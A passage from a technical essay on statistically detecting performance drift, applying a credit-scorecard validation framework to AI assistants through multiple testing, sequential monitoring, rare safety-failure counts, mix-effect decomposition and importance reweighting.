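Wang's procedure tests one metric, but the operator of an AI assistant may track success rates for a dozen programming languages, along with refusals, complaints and several kinds of safety failure. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each now needs a p-value of 0.25% or less to raise an alarm. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real drops harder to detect. When metrics rise and fall together, their false alarms tend to occur together too, so the correction is stricter than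 necessary.

Checking one metric repeatedly causes the same problem. Each check can raise a false alarm by chance, and an operator who checks long enough will almost certainly get one. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common rule that compares a rolling window of recent scores with a baseline and repeats a 5% test after every observation. On two datasets, the rule raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A method designed for continuous checking had a false-alarm rate of 3%.

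Under Wang's third row, a bank that can't confirm a breach checks more often, but Wang does not adjust the confidence interval for the extra checks. This makes a false alarm more likely. If the true fall exactly equals the threshold, each check has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that the fall exceeds it. Over twelve independent monthly checks, the chance of at least one such error is about 26%.

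*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test based on the model's risk, which in the simplest case is its error rate. The test stays valid no matter how often the operator checks the results.

1. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and an acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%.
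2. From the reference data, it computes an upper bound on the old error rate. This allows for the uncertainty that the ECB's test ignores.
3. As new results arrive, it keeps updating a lower bound on the current error rate. The bound comes from a confidence sequence, which is constructed to be correct at all times simultaneously with a stated probability.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds the upper bound on the old one plus the tolerance.

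If the coding assistant's error rate was 19% in the reference period, with an upper bound of 20%, and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds 25%. The operator can check after every request without raising the probability of a false alarm above 5%. But at any given moment the bound is looser than the bound from a single planned test, so the operator needs more data to detect the same drop in performance.

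The tolerance also keeps the test from raising an alarm over changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with the alarm's tolerance set at 10 points. Only one type of distortion, shifting the digits, consistently set off the alarm, although people find shifted digits easy to read.

The method is limited for AI assistants because it requires correct labels for at least some of the new cases and assumes that the cases are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that interactions with a language model may depend on earlier ones. An operator could treat each user session as one observation, but this would not help if the same users keep returning.

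The test for a drifting population also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If an assistant works well for a year and then fails, the good year will keep the average low and delay the alarm for some time. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one.

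### Rare safety failures

Some of the most important metrics count events that almost never happen, such as an assistant deleting a user's files without permission. Suppose this happens in 1 of 10,000 sessions and the rate doubles to 2 in 10,000. The number of sessions needed in each period is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. The answer is about 235,000 sessions per period, in which the operator would expect some 24 failures before the change and 47 after it. With 10,000 sessions per period, it would expect one failure and then two. Even after the rate had doubled, there would be a 14% chance of seeing none at all.

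This calculation assumes that the operator recognises every failure and never flags a harmless session. If an AI judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions, the flagged share rises only from about 11 to 12 in 10,000 when real failures double. Detecting that difference takes about 1.8 million sessions per period, unless people review the flagged sessions and discard the harmless ones.

Laboratory tests have the same difficulty. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure. If 2,000 independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is still about 15 in 10,000.

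The method in that paper estimates how often a particular failure occurs on a given prompt by deliberately making the failure more common. It applies to fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a narrower set of data. The researcher shifts the model's output probabilities in the direction opposite to the change fine-tuning made, measures the failure rate where failures are frequent, and extrapolates back to the unshifted model along a straight line in the logarithms of the rates. An operator who wants the overall rate across user requests would also need to know which prompts users send.

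*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also extrapolates, but across prompts. Its method might use 100 failed attempts to make a model misbehave to predict whether any of 100,000 similar attempts would succeed. It relies on a regular pattern in how the highest risk grows with the number of attempts. An operator can use either method to anticipate failures too rare to count. Both provide weaker evidence that a rate has changed between two periods, because the change may also have altered the pattern used to extrapolate.

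An operator should investigate a severe failure without waiting for statistical significance. One deleted database is enough reason to find out what happened in that session, even if a single case provides almost no evidence about whether such failures have become more common.

### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no change, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. With 50 graded requests per period, the coding assistant's interval runs from −36.8% to +2.3%. A manager who reported that "the test found no degradation" would dismiss a possible fall of more than a third. Companies can make the same mistake without any test by attributing a series of complaints to normal variation.

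A power calculation before the test shows how likely the test is to detect a fall of a given size. If the assistant's true success rate drops from 81% to 67%, a test with 50 requests per period has only about a 37% chance of finding a significant difference, so the result will probably be non-significant even though the assistant has become much worse. With 150 requests per period, the chance rises to 80%, and a non-significant result begins to count as evidence that the fall was smaller than 14 points.

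An equivalence test answers the question more directly. Where an ordinary test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that performance has changed by at least some margin that matters, and the company has to produce evidence that the change is smaller. In the usual version, the company computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and concludes that performance is equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

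Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the success rate moves from 81% to 80.5%. With 2,000 requests per period, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.6 points, so the company can conclude that performance has not fallen by as much as 3 points. With 200 requests per period, the interval runs from −7.0 to +6.0 points, which is too wide to support that conclusion. An ordinary test would find no significant change in either case.

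Wang's table already contains a test of this kind. In both rows that end the analysis, the whole interval lies above the threshold, so the data rule out a breach at the chosen level of confidence. A validator who stops whenever the interval includes zero may stop before the data rule out a breach. A fifth row, for intervals that include both zero and the threshold, would prevent this. The result in that row would be inconclusive, and the validator should collect more data before deciding whether to go on to step 2.

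## Adjusting for a changed mix of known segments

After confirming a breach, the validator uses step 2 of the credit framework to test whether changes in the bank's business explain it. The overall KS can fall because the bank now lends more through products on which the scorecard works poorly, even if the scorecard ranks borrowers within each product as well as before.

### The four parts of the change

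The validator divides the portfolio into segments, such as products or sales channels, and finds those that exist in both periods. Each shared segment g gets a weight:

w_g = (current share of g) / (reference share of g)

Both shares count only borrowers in shared segments. If a product grew from 20% to 30% of these borrowers, its weight is 1.5, and each of its old borrowers counts one and a half times. Recomputing the old KS with these weights gives the KS the bank would have had in the reference period with today's product mix. Wang then splits the observed change into four parts:

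KS_cur − KS_ref = (KS_cur − KS_cur,shared) + (KS_cur,shared − KS_adj) + (KS_adj − KS_ref,shared) + (KS_ref,shared − KS_ref)

"Shared" means the calculation leaves out segments found in only one period, and KS_adj is the reweighted reference value. In the earlier example, where a bank's KS fell from 50 to 35, suppose the reference KS was 48 without the discontinued loan.

| Part | Calculation | Change in KS |
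|---|---|---|
| New segments | 35 − 36 | −1 |
| Residual gap | 36 − 46 | −10 |
| Mix effect among shared segments | 46 − 48 | −2 |
| Closed segments | 48 − 50 | −2 |
| Total | 35 − 50 | −15 |

The parts always add up to the total because the intermediate values cancel. They would add up even if the validator had assigned borrowers to segments at random, so an exact sum is not evidence that the segments are sensible.

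At the gateway, Wang uses only the residual gap and divides it by the adjusted reference value, which gives −10/46, or −21.7%. Dividing by the original KS of 50, as Wang does when reporting the four parts together, gives exactly −20%. With a threshold of 20%, the choice of denominator could determine whether the investigation continues.

The adjusted fall is also subject to sampling error. Wang computes a confidence interval in step 1 but not for the adjusted fall, so a validator who finds a fall of 21.7% moves on to step 3 even if chance could account for the 1.7 points above the threshold. Repeating the bootstrap with the weights applied would show how uncertain the adjusted fall is.

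### Wang's simulations

Wang tested the split on four synthetic portfolios.

| What Wang changed | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two products went from a 70:30 split to 30:70 | KS fell from 59.8% to 45.8%; residual gap −1.5% | Stop |
| A product with 40% of borrowers closed, and a new one took 30% | KS fell from 68.9% to 55.0%; residual gap −1.4% | Stop |
| The scorecard separated borrowers less well within both products; shares stayed equal | Residual gap of 47.2%; all other parts zero | Go to step 3 |
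| All of these at once | Fall of 16.5%, of which the residual gap made up 7.1% | Not stated |

In the first portfolio, nothing changed within either product. The scorecard separated defaulters from other borrowers well on one product and poorly on the other, and the second product's share of the portfolio grew. KS fell by 14 points, or 23% of its original value, so a bank with a 20% threshold would have investigated the scorecard even though it worked as well as before on each product.

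The fourth portfolio has the opposite problem. Separation had weakened in both surviving products, but the 16.5% fall would not have triggered step 2 because it did not meet the −20% threshold that Wang used in step 1.

In all four cases, the procedure worked with the same segments that Wang had used to generate the data. A real bank has only the segments it records, which may not match the ones that affect the scorecard's performance.

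### Why KS is not an average of segment values

The overall success rate is the average of the segments' rates, weighted by their shares. The overall KS is not a weighted average of the segments' KS values, for two reasons. It measures the gap between defaulters and payers at a single score for the whole portfolio, while each product may have its widest gap at a different score. It also measures defaulters as a share of all defaulters and payers as a share of all payers, so a risky product has more influence on the defaulters' curve than on the payers' curve.

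Suppose a bank has two equally large products with the same default rate. On the first, every defaulter scores 400 and every payer 500. On the second, every defaulter scores 600 and every payer 700. KS is 100 within each product. In the combined portfolio, half the defaulters and none of the payers score 400 or lower, while all the defaulters and half the payers score 600 or lower. The gap between the two groups' shares never exceeds 50 points, so the combined KS is 50.

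The KS of the whole portfolio can also be higher than that of any segment. Suppose each of two products has 1,000 borrowers. On the first, every borrower scores 500 and 20% of them default. On the second, every borrower scores 700 and 2% of them default. Within each product, the scores don't separate defaulters from payers, so KS is zero. Across the portfolio, 200 of the 220 defaulters (91%) score 500, compared with 800 of the 1,780 payers (45%), so KS is 46.

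A validator therefore has to reweight individual borrowers and recompute both curves. Averaging the products' KS values with new shares would give the wrong benchmark. The weights correct only for changes in each product's share. If the default rate on the second product rose from 2% to 10%, the combined KS would drop from 46 to about 20, and the entire drop would appear in the residual gap.

### The coding assistant's 14 points

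The calculation is easier for the coding assistant. Routine requests went from 70% to 50% of the total, so their weight is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Hard requests went from 30% to 50% and have a weight of about 1.67. The old success rates at the new mix give

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75

The success rate would have fallen from 81% to 75% even if the assistant had done as well as before on both kinds of request, so the mix effect is 6 points. The remaining 8-point fall, to 67%, comes from worse results within the segments, with 3 points from routine requests and 5 from hard ones. Starting from the new success rates and the old mix would give a slightly different split.

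At the gateway, the remaining fall is 8/75, or 10.7%. The company's threshold is 15%, so under Wang's rule it would stop here and attribute the breach mainly to changed requests, even though more than half of the drop occurred within segments. It should still find out why the assistant now fails on 16% of routine requests instead of 10%.

This arithmetic is much older than credit scorecards. Epidemiologists call it direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates between populations with different age mixes. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a difference in rates into these two parts. Economists apply a regression version, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to wage gaps.

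### Evidence from lending

A new scorecard changes the mix of borrowers because the bank rejects some applicants it would once have accepted and accepts others it would have rejected. Lenders call these applicants the swap set. In *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring*, Kritzinger and van Vuuren describe a scorecard whose Gini coefficient among accepted applicants was 36% at development and 48% after launch. Adjusting the development figure for the swap set raised it to 45%, so the change in who was accepted accounted for 9 of the 12 points of apparent improvement.

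The adjustment also matters for later monitoring. If the Gini then fell from 48% to 40%, it would be below the adjusted benchmark of 45%, but a bank still using 36% would think its scorecard was doing better than expected. These figures come from one scorecard, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

Many lenders watch for changes in mix with the population stability index (PSI):

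PSI = Σ_i (c_i − r_i) × ln(c_i / r_i)

Here r_i and c_i are the shares of group i in the reference and current periods. The groups may be score bands, products or values of an input. A common rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. For the coding assistant,

PSI = (0.5 − 0.7) × ln(0.5/0.7) + (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.17

PSI uses only the shares, so it would still be 0.17 if the assistant succeeded on 90% of both hard and routine requests. The mix effect would then be zero. A high PSI is a reason to calculate the mix effect but cannot replace that calculation.

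Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, criticise PSI for not separating harmless drift from harmful drift. They invented a portfolio of 3,300 borrowers and changed it in two ways. In the first, a very safe group grew from 1,000 borrowers to about 6,000 with the same default rate. PSI across the combined groups was 0.75, but the scorecard hardly changed when refitted on the new data. In the second, the groups stayed nearly the same size while the default rate in one small group rose from 5% to 33%. PSI was below 0.005, but one coefficient in the refitted scorecard fell from 2.250 to 0.233.

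Forrest and Djurovic deliberately chose a poorly specified scorecard, which makes the contrast sharper than usual. But no index of input shares could have detected the second change, because it was in the default rates. Forrest (2024), in *Model Shift and Model Risk Management*, proposes weighting the terms of PSI by how strongly each group's growth would change the model. In the invented portfolio, one extra borrower in the most sensitive group counts about 120 times as much as one in a large, stable group. This index still uses only the inputs, so a bank can compute it immediately, while defaults may take 12 months to appear.

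### What the segments of an AI system are

A lender knows from the application form which product a borrower applied for and through which channel. An AI company knows the customer's subscription plan, country and app, but it has to infer the topic, difficulty and purpose of a request from the text.

One approach is to define the categories in advance and have a language model assign them, as OpenAI does for the ChatGPT usage data it publishes. The classifier receives a user's message and the earlier messages in the conversation, and assigns a label such as translation, computer programming or "unclear" according to written instructions. OpenAI then combines these labels into seven topics. Other classifiers determine whether a message relates to work and which occupational activity it belongs to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 such activities in nearly 100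 countries. No researcher reads the messages, and OpenAI adds random noise to the published shares to protect privacy.

The other approach builds the categories from the conversations. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries lie close together, and groups nearby ones into clusters. A model titles each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader groups. Analysts see only clusters with enough conversations to hide individual users. One cluster in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers financial analysis, valuation and modelling for specific companies.

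Prewritten categories are easy to compare over time but may miss the differences that affect performance. Clustering can find uses nobody thought of, but rerunning it may change the boundaries between categories. For step 2, the company needs to classify both periods with the same set of categories.

Mix adjustments can easily go wrong when the segment shares being compared were measured differently. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reported on a 2025 OpenAI paper in which 24% of ChatGPT use was information-seeking, up from 14% a year earlier. Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release puts the share at about one in five and shows a smaller increase than the earlier data. An analyst who took the old share from one release and the new share from the other would find a mix effect that came partly from the change in measurement. Anthropic's reports have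 a similar problem. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), the March report sorts tasks by the 2019 version of an occupational classification, while the earlier ones used the 2010 version.

Independent evaluators rarely know each segment's share of usage. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a handful of companies hold the real usage data, and public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of aggregate Claude usage but collected the data itself.

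### How the mix of requests has changed

The mix of requests to AI systems can change a lot within months. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) analyses OpenAI's October 2026 release, which draws on a million consumer messages a month. Anthropic's March report compares a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, with an earlier sample.

| Service and period | Category | Share before | Share after |
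|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to September 2026 | Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| | Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| | Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| | Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| | Work-related requests (all topics) | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| | Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| | Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |

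Part of the decline in programming probably reflects a move to other products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to its API, which its coding agent uses. A company that monitors only its chat service would see its coding segment shrink, and the remaining coding requests may be easier or harder than the ones that left.

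Some changes in the mix of requests follow the calendar. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which follows ChatGPT users who agreed to share their conversations, finds that questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break. If an assistant succeeded on 90% of personal requests and 80% of all others, its overall rate would be 83.5% on weekdays and nearly 85% at weekends. Comparing whole weeks removes this difference, and comparing the same month in different years removes much of the effect of the school calendar.

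An influx of new users could also lower the success rate, even if the system and the list of tasks stayed the same. Anthropic found that conversations succeed about 5 percentage points more often when the user signed up at least six months earlier. With that gap, a fall in these experienced users' share of conversations from 60% to 40% would lower the overall rate by 1 point. Comparing users within the same narrow task reduces the gap to about 3 points, so some of it reflects the choice of task. Adding controls for the model, purpose and country brings it to about 4 points. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded, and people who found it unhelpful may have left before reaching six months.

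Anthropic already splits differences between its products in the same way as step 2. Its June report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a five-point scale, and finds an average difference of 0.37 points between its coding agent and its chat products. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more for the same kind of output, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. This compares products rather than periods, but it shows that an AI company can use the method with inferred categories.

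### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in inferred categories distort the split even when they stay the same over time. Suppose hard requests rise from 30% to 50% of the total, while success stays at 90% on routine requests and 60% on hard ones. The overall rate falls from 81% to 75%, entirely because of the mix. Suppose also that the company's classifier puts a fixed share of each kind of request into the wrong category in both periods.

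| Requests in the wrong category | Measured mix effect | Left over as apparent degradation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points | 0 points |
| 5% | 4.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |

Mislabelled requests make the two categories look more alike, so a shift between them appears to explain less of the fall. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the company would attribute two-thirds of the fall to a change in the assistant, even though the assistant had not changed. The company can estimate the classifier's error rates by having people label a sample of requests from each period, and then use those rates to correct the shares and success rates.

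Labels that depend on the assistant's answers cause the opposite error. Suppose that, out of every 100 requests, 10 routine ones that used to succeed now fail. The users argue with the assistant, and the classifier labels those requests hard because the exchanges are long. The success rate has fallen from 81% to 71% because the assistant got worse. But the share of hard requests appears to have risen from 30% to 40%, so step 2 would attribute 3 of the 10 points to the mix.

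To avoid this, the company should classify a request by the user's first message alone. It should also count tasks or conversations instead of messages. A poor answer often leads to several follow-up messages, so counting messages makes a topic look more popular when the assistant handles it badly.

### New uses and harder tasks

Wang's method sets new segments aside because they have no earlier results to compare with. At the level of occupational tasks, this may remove little, because almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier samples. The traffic shares of smaller categories change faster. For example, automated trading and sales outreach each at least doubled their share of traffic on Anthropic's API in three months.

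A fixed list of categories can also hide a new use. If the list has no label for it, the classifier will put it under "other", a category that exists in both periods. Step 2 will then treat "other" as a shared segment and compare the new requests with unrelated old ones. An operator can guard against this by reading a sample of the requests in "other", or clustering them, whenever the category's share or success rate changes.

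Finer categories group similar requests together but leave fewer graded examples in each. If a category grows from 0.1% to 2% of traffic, each of its graded examples gets a weight of about 20. A reference sample of 2,000 graded requests would include about two from that category, and those two results would determine 2% of the benchmark.

Requests can also become harder within a segment as users learn what a system can do. Anthropic estimates how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt, and the figure is almost one year higher for each additional year since the user signed up. But the average over all conversations fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users joined. Segment weights do not correct for changes in difficulty within a segment. Correcting for those requires reweighting on many features at once.

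The mix may also depend on the system's own quality. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), OpenAI compared 19 types of business department and found that use of its most capable models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on a test of professional tasks. The correlation was a modest 0.34 and does not prove that better results caused the growth. New features can also change the mix. Anthropic added file creation and persistent memory to Claude.ai between two of its reports, and the share of conversations in which people worked alongside Claude rose by 5 points to 52% (Anthropic, 2026).

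A mix effect is ambiguous because a change to the system can cause it. If an update makes the assistant worse at routine requests, some users may take those requests to a competitor. Hard requests will then make up a larger share of the remaining requests, and step 2 will show a mix effect that the update caused. The company should check whether a shift in the mix began before or after a change to its system.

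### Misuse detectors and base rates

When misuse becomes rarer, a detector's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) falls, as with the malicious-message filter described earlier. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attempts to misuse an AI system and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The table gives the counts for a million requests.

| | 1% of traffic is misuse | 0.1% of traffic is misuse |
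|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 900 |
| False flags | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

Reviewers who used to find misuse in about half of flagged requests now find it in one in twelve, and could wrongly conclude that the detector has broken.

Step 2 handles this correctly if the company treats misuse and harmless requests as the two segments. Misuse gets a weight of 0.1 and harmless requests get about 1.01. The reweighted reference data predict a precision of 8%, which leaves no residual gap.

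The difficulty is finding out how common misuse is. The company could work backwards from the share of requests that the detector flags:

misuse share = (flagged share − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01)

But this formula assumes that the detector still catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, which is what the investigation is supposed to test. If the detector started to miss most misuse, the flagged share would fall and the formula would underestimate the misuse rate. The company needs an independent estimate of that rate, for example from people who review a random sample of all traffic. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten cases of misuse, so the estimate would be rough.

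## Reweighting old data to match the new inputs

Step 3 of the credit framework corrects for changes within segments by comparing the two periods on many inputs at once and recalculating the reference KS for borrowers like today's.

### From a classifier to a benchmark

To reweight by loan product alone, a validator can count how common each product is in each period. But with twenty inputs, almost every borrower has a unique combination of values, so counting doesn't work. Wang instead uses a domain classifier, a model that predicts which period a borrower came from.

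1. The validator pools the borrowers from products that exist in both periods, with the step 2 weights applied to the reference borrowers.
2. The classifier learns to predict the period from the product and the scorecard's inputs. It does not see who defaulted.
3. The validator converts each reference borrower's predicted probability of being current, p̂(x), into an importance weight, where η is the share of current borrowers in the pool:

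w(x) = [(1 − η)/η] × [p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x))]

4. The validator multiplies this by the step 2 weight and recomputes the reference KS.
5. The validator applies the bank's threshold again, this time to the fall from the new benchmark to the current KS.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a borrower comes from the current period depend on how common borrowers with similar inputs are in each period and on how many borrowers each period contributes to the pool. The factor (1 − η)/η removes the effect of the periods' different sample sizes. Suppose the pool has 20,000 reference and 5,000 current borrowers, so η is 0.2. A reference borrower with p̂ = 0.2 gets a weight of 1, because similar borrowers are as common now as before. One with p̂ = 0.5 gets a weight of 4.

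Steps 2 and 3 correct the same kind of change, covariate shift, at different levels of detail. For a borrower with product g and other inputs x, the full importance weight has two factors:

P_cur(g, x)/P_ref(g, x) = [P_cur(g)/P_ref(g)] × [P_cur(x | g)/P_ref(x | g)]

Step 2 calculates the product factor from counts, and step 3 estimates the other factor. If the validator trained the classifier without the step 2 weights, the classifier would also learn the change in product mix, and the combined weight would correct for that change twice. Which changes each step corrects for depends on the bank's records. For example, a bank that treated income bands as segments would correct for a change in income in step 2.

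### The two simulations

Wang tested step 3 on two synthetic portfolios.

| | Riskier borrowers | Worse scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| What Wang changed | A high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers | The scores separated defaulters less well; the inputs kept the same distribution |
| Reference KS | 51.3% | 74.6% |
| Current KS | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Classifier AUC | 0.772 | 0.644 |
| Reweighted reference KS | 20.7% | 75.4% |
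| Change left after reweighting | +3.9% | −63.8% |
| Outcome | Stop | Go to step 4 |

The procedure gave the right answer both times, but the AUC of 0.644 is oddly high. A classifier has nothing to learn from inputs with identical distributions, so its AUC should be about 0.5, yet Wang describes 0.644 as close to the uninformative baseline. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the samples were tiny, because with 500 borrowers per period the random error in the AUC is only about 0.02.

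The most likely cause is overfitting, in which a flexible classifier memorises accidental patterns in its training data and so scores well on those data. This is an inference, because Wang doesn't report the type of classifier, the sample size or whether the AUC came from held-out borrowers. The other simulation also suggests overfitting. If only the high-risk group's share changed, even a classifier that knew each borrower's group could not have a true AUC above 0.70, but Wang reports 0.772.

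Overfitting had little effect here, since the benchmark moved by less than a point. With more inputs or fewer borrowers, overfitting could make the weights partly random and move the benchmark much further. A validator can reduce the problem by training the classifier on half of the data, computing weights and AUC on the other half, and then swapping the halves. Refitting the classifier on shuffled period labels shows what AUC it reaches when the inputs don't differ systematically between periods.

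### What the method assumes

The reweighted KS is a fair benchmark only if the classifier uses every relevant input. If job security affects default and has worsened since the reference period, but the bank doesn't record it, the weights cannot correct for the change.

Reweighting also requires common support, meaning that the reference period must include every kind of borrower the bank has now. If the bank had no self-employed borrowers last year, reweighting last year's data can't show how well the scorecard would have ranked them.

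Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome must be unchanged. Step 3 effectively tests this assumption, because if the other two hold, a gap that remains after reweighting is evidence that the relation has changed. If either of the other two fails, the gap may instead come from an unrecorded input or a new kind of borrower, but Wang's sequence still attributes it to the model.

### Comparing the periods on the inputs they share

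Cai and colleagues take a different approach to limited overlap. Instead of making one period resemble the other, they compare both on a shared distribution of inputs. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the reference and current periods, the shared distribution is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

It gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods and none to inputs that are missing from either. The method then splits the change in average loss, such as the error rate, into three parts. Write R_ref(x) and R_cur(x) for the average loss on input x in each period, and E_p, E_s and E_q for averages over the reference, shared and current inputs:

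E_q[R_cur] − E_p[R_ref] = (E_s[R_ref] − E_p[R_ref]) + (E_s[R_cur] − E_s[R_ref]) + (E_q[R_cur] − E_s[R_cur])

The first part measures the effect of moving from the reference inputs to the shared ones. The middle part measures how much results worsened between the two periods on the same inputs, and the last part measures the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the current ones. For the coding assistant, about 61% of requests in the shared distribution are routine and 39% are hard.

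| Inputs | Success rates within each type | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (70% routine) | Old | 81.0% |
| Shared (61% routine) | Old | 78.3% |
| Shared (61% routine) | New | 70.7% |
| Current (50% routine) | New | 67.0% |

Worse results on comparable requests account for 7.6 points of the 14-point drop, and changed inputs account for the other 6.4. The corresponding figures in Step 2 were 8 and 6 because that step compared the periods using the current mix of requests.

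The method also uses a domain classifier, but its weights cannot grow without limit. With equal numbers of cases from each period, the weight of a reference case is the classifier's probability that it is current. A reference case with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.99, whereas Wang's formula would give it a weight of 99.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on the West Virginia employment model and two similar ones, all based on census data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Most standard errors were below 1 point.

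| Training data and test population | From reference to shared inputs | Changed relation | From shared to current inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, tested on Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, tested on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, tested on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

In the West Virginia experiment, the researchers deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. The difference in education therefore appeared as a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When the researchers added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

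In the second row, the periods barely overlap. The training data had nobody over 25, so the shared distribution largely excludes older people, and the model's poor results on them appear in the last column. Cai and colleagues knew that the inputs were the cause because they had designed the experiment. An AI company would not know the cause. If an update broke the coding assistant only on a new type of request, the failures would appear in the same column and look like an effect of changed inputs.

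The decomposition is invalid if the periods have no inputs in common. It also applies only to losses that average over individual cases, which includes the coding assistant's success rate but not KS. Cai and colleagues note that a method based on Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over different orderings, does not address differences in overlap.

An average can also hide a severe decline in a small group. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more performance than a set tolerance. They test separately for losses from changed inputs and from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If they find such a subgroup, they run further tests to find a few variables that could explain the loss.

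### How much old data remains after weighting

Reweighting makes the old data less informative, because a few heavily weighted cases come to dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces the formula to work by Kong in 1992. A weighted average varies about as much as an ordinary average of n_eff cases. n_eff ranges from 1, when one case has all the weight, to the full sample size, when all the weights are equal.

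The coding assistant's step 2 weights are mild, so 10,000 old requests have an effective sample size (n_eff) of 8,400. If one type of request instead grew from 1% to 30% of traffic, the 100 old requests of that type would each get a weight of 30, the other 9,900 would each get about 0.71, and n_eff would be about 1,050. For KS, a validator should calculate n_eff separately for defaulters and payers, since the smaller group usually limits the precision.

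The loss is much greater for text. To compare requests, a company would typically convert each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. Suppose these numbers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of each shifts by 0.1 between the periods. With d numbers, the best possible classifier for telling the periods apart has an AUC of Φ(0.1√(d/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and n old cases are worth about n × e^(−0.01d).

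| Number of features | AUC of the best classifier | Value of 10,000 old cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 9,900 |
| 32 | 0.655 | 7,260 |
| 100 | 0.760 | 3,680 |
| 300 | 0.890 | 500 |
| 768 | 0.975 | 5 |

No single feature has changed noticeably, but together the 768 shifts make the periods easy to tell apart. The last column gives the theoretical n_eff. The n_eff computed from an actual sample would usually be higher, because the sample is unlikely to include the rare cases with the most extreme weights, but that would not make the benchmark more reliable.

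Errors in the classifier add to the problem. *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that where old data are scarce, a small error in the predicted probability can produce an arbitrarily large error in the weight. If the old and new periods are the same size, an input with a 0.99 probability of coming from the new period should get a weight of 99. A classifier that predicts 0.999 gives it a weight of 999, even though the prediction is off by less than 0.01.

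### Why more features mean less overlap

The same problem arises in medicine and economics when researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. They want to adjust for many characteristics to avoid missing a relevant one. But the more characteristics they include, the easier it is to predict who received the treatment, and the harder it is to find comparable people in both groups.

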